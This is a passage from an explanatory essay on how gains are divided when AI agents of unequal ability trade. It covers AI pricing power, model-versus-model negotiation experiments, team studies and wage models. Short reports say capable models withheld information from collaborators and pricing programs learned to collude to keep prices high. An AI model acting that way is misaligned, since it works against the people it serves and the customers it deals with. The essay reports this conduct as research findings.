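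Gilboa and Samet's result covers machines that can always get from any internal state to any other. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, explain that this excludes "vengeful" machines, which might punish an opponent forever for one early move. They also show that working out what a machine will do can take a long time. A machine with 21 states can refuse to cooperate until its opponent plays one particular sequence of 20 moves. For any strategy the opponent uses, some machine of this kind will still be refusing to cooperate after about a million rounds.

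The mean-based buyer is also limited and predictable, but it ends up with nothing because it follows its past results and never demands a share. The machine, in contrast, punishes an opponent who refuses its terms. If the buyer in the opening example could not pay more than $6, the seller would do best to accept $6, and the buyer would keep $4.

A stronger agent can use rigid rules as well. Heller and Winter (2013), in *Rule Rationality*, study the strategic advantages of following rules of thumb that opponents can observe. For instance, an AI seller might let buyers inspect its pricing code to prove that it never charges less than $9.99. If the buyer can't pay more than $6, they won't trade, and the $8 is lost. The advantage therefore belongs to whichever side can commit to a rule first and prove it, which may be the stronger one.

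Both players must also be able to gain from cooperating. Gilboa and Samet showed that in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, the rational player can reduce the machine's payoff to what the machine could guarantee itself against any opponent.

Limits can also make an agent easier to trust. Grace (2026), in *When will AI surpass us at being limited?*, argues that people rely on one another partly because they can't easily hide their feelings, change their character or break their promises. An agent that could do all of this perfectly would be harder to trust. Grace suggests that a client might prefer a human accountant to an extremely capable AI system if only the human can be trusted to be unable to hack the client's accounts.

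Being harmless could be worth money to the weaker agent. Suppose an AI accountant charges $2 for a job, but the risk of sabotage and the precautions against it cost the client another $7 on average. A harmless human accountant who does equally good work could charge up to $9. But the human would lose this advantage if AI developers could prove that their systems were safe, or sell a version that lacked the dangerous skills. Grace's argument is also theoretical, without measurements of what clients would pay.

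### Competition between AI suppliers

When two sellers had the same costs, the buyer got the whole $8. The same could happen with AI if several companies sold systems that customers could easily swap for one another. A company that charged much more than the cost of running its system would lose customers to the others, so most of the gains would go to the people and firms that use AI.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, a National Bureau of Economic Research chapter, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) think that open models, new entrants and fast followers might keep prices down in this way. But they warn that economies of scale, exclusive user data, and control over the software and devices through which people reach AI could also lead to a monopoly or a small group of suppliers. Even if ten AI companies compete fiercely, a single supplier of the chips they all need can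 raise its prices and take much of what their customers would have gained.

Sellers that look like rivals may also avoid competing. Hartline's review covers algorithmic collusion, in which companies' pricing programs learn to keep prices high.

Athey and Scott Morton model a small country that imports AI from a foreign supplier. One sector uses only human labour. The other consists of many firms with slightly different products, and each can adopt AI or keep its old method. AI replaces all the unskilled workers in a firm that adopts it, and these workers move to the first sector, which lowers unskilled wages. The supplier can charge a usage fee for each unit of AI and an access fee for each firm.

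The most the AI supplier can charge depends on what it would cost a firm to produce without AI. Suppose the old method costs $10 per unit of output before AI arrives, but only $7 once other firms adopt AI and unskilled wages fall. If the AI method needs $2 of skilled labour per unit, the supplier can charge a usage fee of up to $5 per unit. At a higher fee, a firm would go back to the old method.

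At that fee, the AI method also costs $7. Costs have fallen by $3 only because unskilled workers now earn less. The supplier takes the whole difference in cost between the two methods. The firms are like the buyer who paid $9.99, since they would do just as well without AI at the new wages.

### Real wages and two kinds of fee

The supplier's market power can hurt displaced workers a second time. In this model, even cheap AI typically lowers the real wages of unskilled workers, although the country as a whole can gain. In standard trade models, a higher price for a technology can help the people it displaced, because firms go back to hiring them. Here, firms either adopt AI fully or not at all, so a small price increase makes goods more expensive without bringing any jobs back. Athey and Scott Morton call this combination of displacement and higher prices "double harm".

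A higher usage fee typically lowers real wages for both skilled and unskilled workers when people spend a moderate share of their income on the goods that AI helps to make. Both groups lose if they can easily replace each other in the sector without AI, but unskilled workers may lose less or even gain if that sector uses the two groups in nearly fixed proportions.

A supplier that charges both a usage fee and an access fee has more ways to take the gains. In the usual theory of such pricing, where the number of customers is fixed, a monopolist keeps the usage fee low so that customers buy a lot, then collects their gains through the access fee. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, the access fee also drives some firms out of the market, which leaves consumers with less variety and reduces the country's income. The monopolist therefore usually charges both fees, setting them as high as it can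 without making firms give up AI.

A higher access fee lowers the usage fee that firms will accept. In the example with the $7 method, suppose each firm already pays a licence fee at home, and the AI supplier adds an access fee of the same size. If wages stay the same and a 1% price increase reduces a firm's sales by about 3%, the highest usage fee firms will accept falls from $5 to about $2.95. If a government capped only the access fee, the supplier could raise the usage fee. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that regulators need to consider both fees.

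These results come from a deliberately simple model and are not estimates of what AI suppliers charge or will charge. Much of the harm to the country also depends on the assumption that the supplier's profits go abroad. If the profits stayed in the country and reached many people, they would add to national income.

Athey and Scott Morton also suggest that a country's outside option could get worse over time. If it stops producing something because AI does it more cheaply, it may lose skills and supply chains that are expensive to rebuild. The buyer who could do a job itself for $6 paid at most $5.99. If doing the job itself would cost that buyer $9 after years of paying for the service, the seller could charge $8.99. The buyer would still be right to accept each offer, but it would keep only about $1 instead of the $4 it could once have had without trading.

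## What happens when AI agents of unequal ability trade?

In theory, a stronger agent can take nearly all the gain from a trade or very little of it. Several research groups have recently measured how AI models divide the gains when they bargain. Stronger models often get better terms, but the advantage is usually modest, and some highly capable models bargain badly.

### Anthropic's office market

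In December 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, set up a market in which AI agents traded its employees' belongings. Sixty-nine people from its San Francisco office took part, each with $100 to spend (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Their answers became instructions for agents that posted items, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone.

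Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, its most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants didn't know that the models differed, or which market's deals would be carried out. That market was one of the all-Opus ones. Its agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people then met to hand over the goods.

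The table gives Anthropic's estimates of the effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received as a seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
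| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

Two extra deals is a lot, because the average participant took part in only about 5.4 deals in the real market. The price differences are also large compared with the median price of $12. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

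In the real market, the average participant sold about 2.7 items and bought as many. By a rough calculation, using Haiku instead of Opus would have cost that person about $14 in worse prices, plus whatever they would have gained from the deals they missed.

The price advantage only moves money from one user to another. By Anthropic's estimates, if both the buyer and the seller switched from Haiku to Opus, the two effects on the price would almost cancel, leaving it only 23 cents higher. A better agent therefore gets its user better prices mainly when the other side has a worse one.

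The people with worse agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), participants rated deals made by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results.

Anthropic showed participants the results of all four markets before they ranked the markets, so they weren't relying on memory. They may have cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars. But with only 28 people, the survey could easily have missed a real preference for Opus. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level.

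If people can't tell that a weak agent is costing them money, they have little reason to replace it. They also can't easily make up for the agent's weakness with better instructions. Anthropic found no statistically significant benefit from telling an agent to bargain aggressively, whether the user was buying or selling.

Anthropic calls the project a pilot. The participants were volunteers from one company trading with colleagues, the market wasn't especially competitive, and the test covered only two models, both made by Anthropic. Anthropic also warns that Opus agents may have found better opportunities, in which case the price estimates would overstate their skill at haggling.

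### When a capable model bargains badly

The results change when the models come from different companies. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations using nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each negotiation, a buyer and a seller took turns proposing a quantity of goods and a total payment. The buyer had private information about demand for the goods. Both sides received the formulas for their profits and the cost of each round of delay, but no instructions on what to offer.

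The models reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations. Before subtracting losses from delay, they achieved 95.4% of the largest possible joint gain. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium, and this delay wiped out 21% to 34% of the possible gain, depending on how patient the two sides were. Liang and Xu treat these losses as a stress test. Software can exchange three offers in seconds, so a real company might lose much less.

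More capable models created more value. Each company's most capable model achieved 98.9% of the possible gain before delay costs, compared with 91.0% for the least capable tier. How the two sides split the gain depended more on which company had made the model than on how capable it was.

When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer got an average of 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's Gemini models and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. When the companies' best models bargained with each other, Gemini kept 48% of the gain as the seller and Qwen kept only 27%, although Liang and Xu consider Qwen highly capable.

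This is consistent with Project Deal, which compared two models from the same company. Liang and Xu also found that the stronger of two models from one company got more. Against a seller using OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a buyer using GPT-5.2 got 37.9% of the gain, and a buyer using the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%.

The evidence that the provider matters more than ability is still limited. It rests on three companies. The buyer's share also varied by almost 40 percentage points among the Qwen models, more than the 30-point gap between the Qwen and OpenAI averages. A new version of a model could also bargain quite differently.

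Patience mattered much more than either. The patience stated in each side's instructions accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment's design could explain. As in bargaining theory, the more patient side gets more. The percentage partly reflects how widely Liang and Xu varied patience, but the result also suggests an easy remedy for a weaker party. A company can tell its agent to bargain as if it were in no hurry, even if the company is in a hurry.

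### Why knowing more doesn't always help

Two studies suggest that current models are better at working out what the other side would accept than at using that information to win.

In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models against a program that followed fixed rules. Each model faced the same 1,800 price negotiations, so differences in results came from the models. The test, TERMS-Bench, measures what share of the available gain a model gets.

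Twelve of the 13 models reached a deal in at least 95% of the negotiations where one was possible, but their shares of the gain ranged from 52% to 69%. Of these 12, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest deal rate, 99.9%, and the lowest share, 52%. Newer or larger models didn't always get a larger share. Claude Opus 4.7 got 66%, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, got 69%. Gemma-4-31B, a fairly small model, got 64%, while GPT-5.5 got 61%.

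All 13 models got a smaller share when the program's messages contained honest hints about how tough it intended to be. According to Zhang and colleagues, friendly messages led the models to give away too much, and pressure also led them to make mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the models the exact probabilities of the program's hidden characteristics, such as its price limit and urgency. For Opus 4.7, this closed only 1% of the gap between its results and those of a nearly ideal strategy. Telling it the actual characteristics closed the whole gap. GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, closed almost none of its gap even when told the characteristics. Stronger models are therefore better at acting on known facts, but they still handle uncertainty poorly.

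In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same model, Qwen3-235B, bargain over ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date, colour and warranty. In some trials, one side or both received a list of the other's priorities. A good negotiator would use the list to concede terms it cares little about in return for terms it cares a lot about.

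The models understood the list but didn't use it this way. On a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is the best possible deal, sellers averaged 0.446 and buyers 0.650 when neither had a list. When only the seller had one, the seller's average fell to 0.402 and the buyer's rose to 0.719. The seller's loss could be due to chance, but the buyer's gain probably isn't. Sellers seem to have used the list to offer buyers better deals.

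The final price depended much more on the first price proposed than on how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues also had the agents state what they would give and what they wanted in return before each offer. This didn't make the deals more efficient, and when both sides had lists, the share of failed talks rose from 13% to 20%.

Since both sides used the same model, this experiment measures the value of information, not greater ability. Its sellers may also have conceded more than usual, because Liang and Xu found that Qwen models tend to leave more of the gain to buyers. A model with better planning could learn to exploit the same information, so this protection for the weaker side may not last.

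### Did any weaker side end up with nothing?

On average, less capable agents still benefited from trading with more capable ones. In Liang and Xu's negotiations between models from the same company, GPT-5-mini got about a third of the gain when paired with GPT-5.2. In Project Deal, people with Haiku agents continued to buy and sell, and many were happy with the results.

Weak models gained nothing, or made a loss, in some negotiations. GPT-4o-mini failed to reach a deal in about 48% of the TERMS-Bench negotiations where one was possible, so it gained nothing from those. Its average share was 19%, half of what a simple program got by moving 30% of the way towards its own limit with each offer. But its opponent was a fixed program, so these failures came from its own bargaining, not from a stronger model's refusal to trade.

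Liang and Xu found that some agents agreed to trades that left them worse off than not trading. The least capable models accepted contracts that lost money for one of the parties in 19.2% of their negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and zero for the most capable models. It isn't clear that a stronger opponent was to blame. Liang and Xu recommend using a program to calculate the profit before an agent signs, which could prevent these losses.

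None of these experiments could have produced the no-trade theorem's result, because the theorem assumes that what weaker agents sell is worth less to every buyer. In Project Deal, the agents sold people's belongings, and a snowboard was just as good when a Haiku agent sold it. Opus agents therefore had the usual reasons to buy from Haiku agents, and perhaps an extra one, because Haiku agents charged less.

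The theorem also depends on money running out over time. Project Deal lasted a week, and participants received their remaining money as a gift card, so nobody had to worry about earning back a dollar they spent. In the other experiments, each negotiation was about a single deal. Those experiments were also too short to test whether a seller can exploit a buyer that learns slowly from experience, which takes hundreds of rounds or more.

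### Does a strong agent have any use for a weaker one?

No experiment has directly measured how much a weaker agent's help is worth to a stronger one. The nearest evidence is in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether AI agents do better in teams or alone. An earlier version, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), gives the details.

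They compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind of team the agents worked separately, in another they debated, and in a third one agent directed the rest. The fourth kind combined these methods. Teams and single agents had the same tools and the same total budget for reasoning. The percentages in the last two columns are relative to the single agent's success rate.

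| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 9% better | 35% worse |
| Command-line computing tasks | 34% | 2% better | 19% worse |
| Financial analysis | 35% | 81% better | 57% better |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 2% worse | 15% worse |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 39% worse | 70% worse |
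| Office tasks | 63% | 6% better | 11% worse |

Teams helped most with financial analysis because the work divides easily. One agent can read the news while another reads a company's official filings and a third looks at its operations. In Minecraft, a single agent can look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item. A team split this into researching the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting, although only crafting needed its own agent, and the rest of the team's effort went into messages.

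From these results, Kim and colleagues estimated that extra agents are unlikely to help once a single agent succeeds at about 45% of the tasks. In 15 of 16 further cases (94%), this rule correctly predicted whether teams would help. They call it a practical rule for choosing between teams and single agents, not a universal principle.

The 45% figure is uncertain. In the earlier version, Kim and colleagues estimated it from how the effect of adding agents changes with the single agent's success rate. That relationship was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for the fact that results from the same kind of task tend to be similar (p = 0.105). The office tasks are also an exception, because the best teams did slightly better than single agents even though single agents already succeeded 63% of the time.

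The general pattern resembles the circulating-money model, in which an agent that does more for itself has less reason to buy from others. But in most of these teams every member used the same AI model, so the results mainly concern whether a strong agent needs copies of itself.

Kim and colleagues also tested 13 mixed teams on the web-search task, most of them combining a strong and a weak model from the same company. The seven mixed teams in which one agent directed the others scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. One of the seven combined two strong models, and without it the average loss is about 11 points. Mixed teams whose agents debated as equals scored 2 points higher on average, but that difference is too small to mean much with 100 questions.

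| Team | Success rate | Compared with an all-GPT-5 team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 directs GPT-5-nano agents | 19% | 15 points lower |
| GPT-5-nano directs GPT-5 agents | 21% | 13 points lower |
| Two GPT-5 agents debate with one GPT-5-nano | 56% | 6 points higher |
| One GPT-5 agent debates with two GPT-5-nano | 51% | 1 point higher |

The last row is the most encouraging for weaker agents. The team did no worse when two of its three strong agents were replaced with much weaker ones. But this doesn't prove that the weaker agents contributed anything, since the remaining strong agent may have done most of the useful work.

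The test also leaves out the lower cost of a weaker agent, which is the main reason to hire one. Kim and colleagues gave every team the same amount of reasoning, whichever model did it, and no agent had to pay for help or decide whether it was worth the price. If a weak model costs a tenth as much to run, a strong one could still gain by handing it the easy parts of a job, as comparative advantage predicts.

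Other researchers doubt that teamwork among AI agents helps much. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies and argued that teams often do better only because they use more computing power. In one of the studies, a single attempt by one model was right 67.0% of the time, and five agents debating were right 71.5% of the time. A majority vote of five separate answers, without discussion, was right 74.7% of the time.

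*PACE* also proves that discussion can't add information when all agents have the same evidence. So an agent that reasons less well may still help a stronger one in a discussion because it knows something the stronger one doesn't. People might keep an advantage in knowledge longer than an advantage in skill, at least where AI systems can't easily learn what those people know.

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested Kim and colleagues' rule on tasks where an agent helps a customer while following a company's written policy. A single agent did better than a team at every level of ability tested, including below 45%, and cost much less. However, only two of the test conditions were clearly below 45%, and the agent directing the team couldn't see how the others' tools worked, which may have made the team perform worse than it could have.

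Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) found in *The Collaboration Gap* that models that work well alone often do much worse in pairs. Letting the stronger model start and then hand over to the weaker one recovered much of the loss. The weaker model can then do useful work, but it depends on the stronger one to set the direction.

A strong agent may also fail to help others even when it would lose nothing by helping. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models instructed to maximise their group's total revenue. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. Several capable models withheld information from the others even though they gained nothing by it. Small rewards for sharing made these models more cooperative, which suggests that a stronger agent's contribution can depend on its incentives as well as its ability.

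## Could advanced AI leave people with nothing, or with less than before?

Suppose AI systems stopped buying anything from people and traded only with each other. People could still grow food, build houses and cut hair for one another. They would have the same skills and human customers as before, so it seems that a separate AI economy couldn't make them poorer. Carl and Dina, for example, got nothing from the AI systems, but each still got 75 by trading with the other.

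This floor argument, of which Restrepo's zone without AGI is one version, is right that people lose nothing by being ignored. But it assumes that people keep everything they need to work for one another. Besides skills, they need land, energy and machines, which AI systems also need. The argument also assumes that nobody takes these things by force.

### When AI needs the same land

In this example, with invented numbers, 100 farmers rent 100 fields from landlords who live elsewhere. A farmer with one field grows food worth $20 a day. A farmer with a quarter of a field works it more intensively and grows $10 worth a day. (Output rises with the square root of the land.) Competition among the farmers sets the rent at $10 a day per field, so each farmer rents one field and keeps $10 a day.

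AI companies then offer $20 a day for every field they can get, to use for data centres and solar panels. Imports keep the price of food the same. At the new rent, a farmer does best to rent only a quarter of a field, which costs $5 and leaves the farmer with $5.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rent per field | $10 | $20 |
| Land per farmer | 1 field | ¼ field |
| Each farmer's earnings | $10 | $5 |
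| All farmers' earnings | $1,000 | $500 |
| All landlords' rent | $1,000 | $2,000 |

The farmers' earnings have halved, although they have never dealt with the AI companies. A farmer who needs $6 a day to live can no longer earn it by farming. Yet people as a whole are $500 a day better off, because the landlords gain more than the farmers lose. The floor would hold for the farmers only if they owned their fields. Each could then lease out three-quarters of a field for $15 and farm the rest, making $25 a day instead of $20.

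Tenants can't protect themselves by refusing to deal with the AI companies, because their landlords will still deal with those companies. A community that owns its land is safer. The Old Order Amish, who avoid much modern technology and do much of their trade with one another, show that people can live this way beside a richer economy. But each owner can gain by selling to an AI company, and each sale leaves less land for neighbours who rent.

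### Does scarce compute protect wages?

Most people earn their living from work, so much of the debate is about wages. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, accepts that AI may become better than people at every task. He still thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that most people will have well-paid jobs. He argues this by applying comparative advantage to compute, which AI needs and people don't.

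Smith reposted the essay on his blog, Noahpinion, two years later and kept its example of a doctor. In one hour, a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 of value in the same hour. Moving the compute from engineering to medicine would lose $1,000, so the human treats the patient, even though the AI would produce five times as much value doing so.

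The human doctor's job is safe only while the compute is worth more in other uses. If enough engineering were done that another hour of it was worth only $900, some of the compute would move to medicine. Smith replies that this won't happen, however cheap AI becomes, because more AI makes society richer, people spend the extra wealth, and their spending raises the value of AI's best uses.

But greater wealth doesn't guarantee this. The total value of compute can rise while each unit becomes less valuable, as often happens when something becomes plentiful. In Restrepo's model, the value of a unit of compute falls as compute expands, until it reaches a constant level.

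Smith's argument also requires AI to be limited by something that doesn't limit people, such as compute, rather than by energy or land, which people also need. He points out that horses disappeared from cities after motor vehicles arrived because people had more profitable uses for the land and care that horses needed. Horses could still pull things, and their food had become cheaper. If more energy were all it took to make more compute, AI's owners could bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food.

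Smith doubts that energy is the only limit. The cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, according to a rule of thumb called Rock's law, while energy prices have changed little over time. Something other than energy must therefore be making chips harder to produce. In the repost, he also recommends laws to stop data centres from using too much of the energy and land that people need.

In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, a 2024 email exchange, Newman asks why anyone who wanted only to maximise wealth would stop building chip factories. If compute is scarce, human work is useful, but making more compute is also profitable. Farmland could hold solar panels, and the materials for houses could go into robots. Smith answers that it depends on the technology.

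The two agree that people would have plenty of work if nature or the law limited AI's expansion. Without such a limit, people could still live well if governments shared out the wealth. With neither a limit nor redistribution, much of the population could become very poor if AI could replace every human skill. They disagree mainly about whether a natural limit exists, which Newman doubts. Neither thinks comparative advantage alone settles whether AI would leave people worse off.

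### Could wages fall below subsistence?

Matthew Barnett is more pessimistic. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published by Epoch AI in 2025, he guesses that there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence level before 2045, and a two in three chance that they will before 2125. Wages below that level wouldn't buy enough food to stay alive.

Barnett starts from a standard formula for the output of an economy:

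Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

Here L is labour, K is capital such as machines and buildings, W is land, and A is the level of technology. The exponents a, b and c are positive and add up to 1, so doubling labour, capital and land together doubles output. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output:

wage = a × A × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

Because a is less than 1, more labour lowers the wage. Barnett treats AGI as extra labour because he defines it as technology that can replace human workers in every task. The table below holds land fixed and uses exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. These exponents are illustrative and aren't Barnett's.

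| Change | Wage compared with before |
|---|---|
| 100 times as much labour | 16% |
| 100 times as much labour and capital | 63% |
| A million times as much labour and capital | 25% |
| The same, with technology four times as productive | 100% |

If AI multiplies faster than factories, roads and railways, wages fall sharply. When capital catches up, wages recover most of the loss, but not all of it, because the amount of land is fixed. With a land exponent of only 0.1, fairly modest technological progress can make up the difference. If labour and capital both grew a millionfold, technology would need to become only four times as productive to return wages to their original level.

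Barnett accepts that technology may well keep wages up for many years after AGI arrives. He is pessimistic about the long run because progress must eventually slow. If productivity grew by 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would increase by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good reason to expect a limit, but it doesn't help much in predicting when the limit will matter. At 1% a year, the fourfold improvement in the table takes about 139 years. Barnett's odds for the next century therefore depend on his judgement of how quickly AI, capital and technology will each grow.

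Wages could stay below subsistence because AI would remove the usual check on how far they can fall. In an economy where only people work, wages too low to live on cause starvation, which leaves fewer workers and pushes wages up again. If AI can do the same work, the lowest sustainable wage is the cost of running the AI, which could be less than the cost of feeding a person.

Barnett's prediction is about wages, not welfare. Epoch AI points out in a note to the essay that people could still live well, perhaps on income that doesn't come from work.

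People might also lose access to machines, even though machines, unlike land, can be manufactured. Suppose a worker makes 5 chairs a day by hand and 50 with a machine that rents for 20 chairs a day, which leaves the worker 30. The worker would pay at most 45 chairs a day in rent. If an AI system can make 500 chairs a day with the same machine, its owner can pay far more. If the owner outbids the worker, the worker has to go back to making 5 chairs a day by hand.

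Building more machines doesn't help workers as long as AI can use each new one as well as the last, because AI's owners will still outbid workers for it. More machines would help if AI's owners eventually had all they could use profitably. Workers could also keep any tools that were more valuable when used by people. The argument therefore requires that AI produce more than people do with every kind of equipment. Workers in Restrepo's model don't face this problem, because the model includes no equipment other than compute.

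*What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) objects to treating AI as extra human workers. If one AI system could do the work of 1,000 software engineers but only two economists, it would not be a perfect substitute for human labour. Even people with and without college degrees are imperfect substitutes. When AI's advantages vary between tasks, more AI lets everyone specialise further, so each person can produce more. Engines, by contrast, outperformed horses by about the same factor at everything horses did.

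Tabarrok admits that producing more doesn't guarantee higher wages, because the price of what people make could fall faster than their output grows. He expects new technology, more capital and spending by people who own AI to prevent this. He would worry more if AI's intelligence stopped improving while robots became good at physical work, since AI would then have the same strengths as people without producing much new technology.

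His objection weakens the claim that AI would flood the labour market, but it doesn't address the shortage of land. The AI companies in the earlier example did no farming, so they weren't competing with the farmers for work, but they still halved the farmers' earnings by competing for fields.

### Wages tied to the cost of compute

Restrepo reaches a conclusion between Smith's and Barnett's. In his model, wages don't collapse, but they stop growing with the economy. He explains this by distinguishing bottleneck work from supplementary work.

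Bottleneck work is work that the economy needs more of as it grows. If its amount stayed the same, its value would rise without limit. Restrepo suggests food, energy and science as examples. The amount of supplementary work can stay the same while the economy grows, without its value rising without limit. He suggests that it may include crafts, literature and hospitality.

Suppose AI does everything except nursing, and nursing is a bottleneck. As compute grows, the rest of the economy expands, and an hour of nursing becomes more valuable. Eventually that hour is worth more than the compute needed to replace it, so hospitals start using compute for nursing too. If replacing an hour of nursing takes 10 units of compute, worth $3 each, no hospital will pay a nurse more than $30 an hour. But the nurse can still earn $30, because each hour she works frees 10 units of compute for other uses.

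Supplementary work may be left entirely to people, but it pays even less relative to the cost of replacing them. Potters, for example, keep their jobs because they earn less than the compute needed to make their pots would cost. If they earned more, companies would automate pottery.

In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, total output becomes

output = A × (Q + H)

Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute it would take to replace all human workers, and A is now the value of one unit of compute. Total wages are A × H, so the labour share is H/(Q + H). The table below sets A at $1 and H at 100.

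| Compute | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200 | $100 | 50% |
| 900 | $1,000 | $100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | $10,000 | $100 | 1% |

Output grows fifty-fold between the first row and the last, while total wages don't change. Workers' share of income shrinks because almost all the new income goes to the owners of compute.

Restrepo's figures give a rough idea of how far away this is. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second, and that of a human brain at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would total between 8 × 10²⁴ and 8 × 10²⁷. The world's compute would have to double about 13 times to match the lower figure and 23 times to match the higher one. But AI may need much more or much less compute than a brain to do the same job.

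Wages can keep rising if AI also does scientific research. In Restrepo's extended model, better technology multiplies the output of both compute and people. His equations imply that wages then grow as fast as technology, although he doesn't say this explicitly. If compute grows by 20% a year and technology by 10%, wages grow by 10% a year and output by about 30%. Smith would then be right that wages could keep rising, even though labour's share of income would shrink towards zero.

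Restrepo and Barnett disagree because they make different assumptions about technology and scarcity. Barnett expects technological progress to run out and land or energy to stay scarce. In Restrepo's main model, only labour and compute are scarce, and in the extended model, technology has no upper limit.

Even if total wages never fall below their level before AGI, individual workers can lose a lot. When a shortage of compute holds back automation, wages change gradually, because companies automate a task only once they have compute to spare. When companies have plenty of compute but need better algorithms, a breakthrough can cut wages overnight. A specialist who earns $200 an hour because nobody else can do a vital job might then earn $40, the cost of the compute that can now do it.

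### What if compute stops being scarce?

Smith and Restrepo argue that human work keeps some value because compute always has another use. In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, Garicano (2025) considers what would happen if the economy had more compute than problems worth solving.

In his model, each solved problem is worth 1, and every person or AI system can solve a certain fraction of problems. Anyone who fails can ask someone more knowledgeable for help. AI's effect on wages depends on whether compute is scarce and whether AI is autonomous, meaning it can tackle a problem without human involvement.

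| Situation | People who know less than the AI | Who earns the income |
|---|---|---|
| More problems than compute | Work with help from AI or human experts | Workers and owners of compute |
| More compute than problems, autonomous AI | Unemployed | Mostly owners of the problems |
| More compute than problems, AI that needs a person | Work with AI, at wages close to those of experts | Workers |

The case in the middle row is bad for workers because opportunities to work become as scarce as the farmers' fields. If autonomous AI solves 80% of problems and compute is free, a company will pay 0.80 for the right to attempt one. A person who solves 60% of problems can't match this bid, even by working for nothing. This happens in Garicano's model even without a shortage of land or energy.

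New problems can prevent it. Garicano supposes that businesses can turn a messy human need into a clear task for AI at a fixed cost, which covers things like providing data and checking the result. If creating a task costs 0.30, businesses create new ones until compute is scarce again and earns the remaining 0.50. Workers then earn positive wages because they save valuable compute. If it costs 0.90, businesses create no new tasks, and the less knowledgeable workers stay unemployed.

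This protection depends on the cost of creating a new task staying fixed, however many tasks businesses create. If businesses met the easy needs first, each new task would cost more to create, and compute could eventually grow faster than the number of tasks. A positive wage may also be too low to live on.

Garicano uses radiology to show why autonomy matters. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, and by 2017 an AI model had beaten radiologists on some benchmarks. Yet in 2025, radiologists' pay and the demand for them were both at record highs. Garicano's explanation is that the systems still needed a person, partly because real cases vary and someone has to be legally responsible.

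In Garicano's model, AI competes with people problem by problem, whereas *Organizing Intelligence* models competition between whole firms. Its main example has 12 specialists, six coders and six writers, and two coordinators who help them work together. Firms can also run copies of an AI system at a cost of 1 each, and anyone who doesn't work for a firm gets 0.25.

| Ability of AI | Specialist's wage | Coordinator's wage |
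|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| Matches the average person | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| Better than everyone at coding and writing, average at coordinating | 0.39 | 0.48 |

All 14 people keep their jobs when AI matches the average person, because a team of people with different strengths outperforms a team of identical AI copies. But their wages fall by about a third, which seems to contradict Restrepo's result that total wages can't fall.

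Falling prices help reconcile the two results, because AI also makes the workers' product cheaper. By a rough calculation from the paper's numbers, its price also falls by about a third, so the average wage buys as much of the product as before. The workers are worse off only when they buy things that haven't become cheaper. Restrepo measures wages by what they buy across the whole economy, while this example follows workers in two markets.

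The example also assumes a fixed income for people outside these firms. When this income is 1 instead of 0.25, all 12 specialists can lose their jobs at once. In the paper, this happens when AI becomes so good at coordinating that firms staffed only by AI can produce more cheaply than human teams. The specialists can still earn 1 elsewhere. But if people outside these firms live by farming rented land, AI could reduce that income too.

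### If the stronger agent can take what it wants

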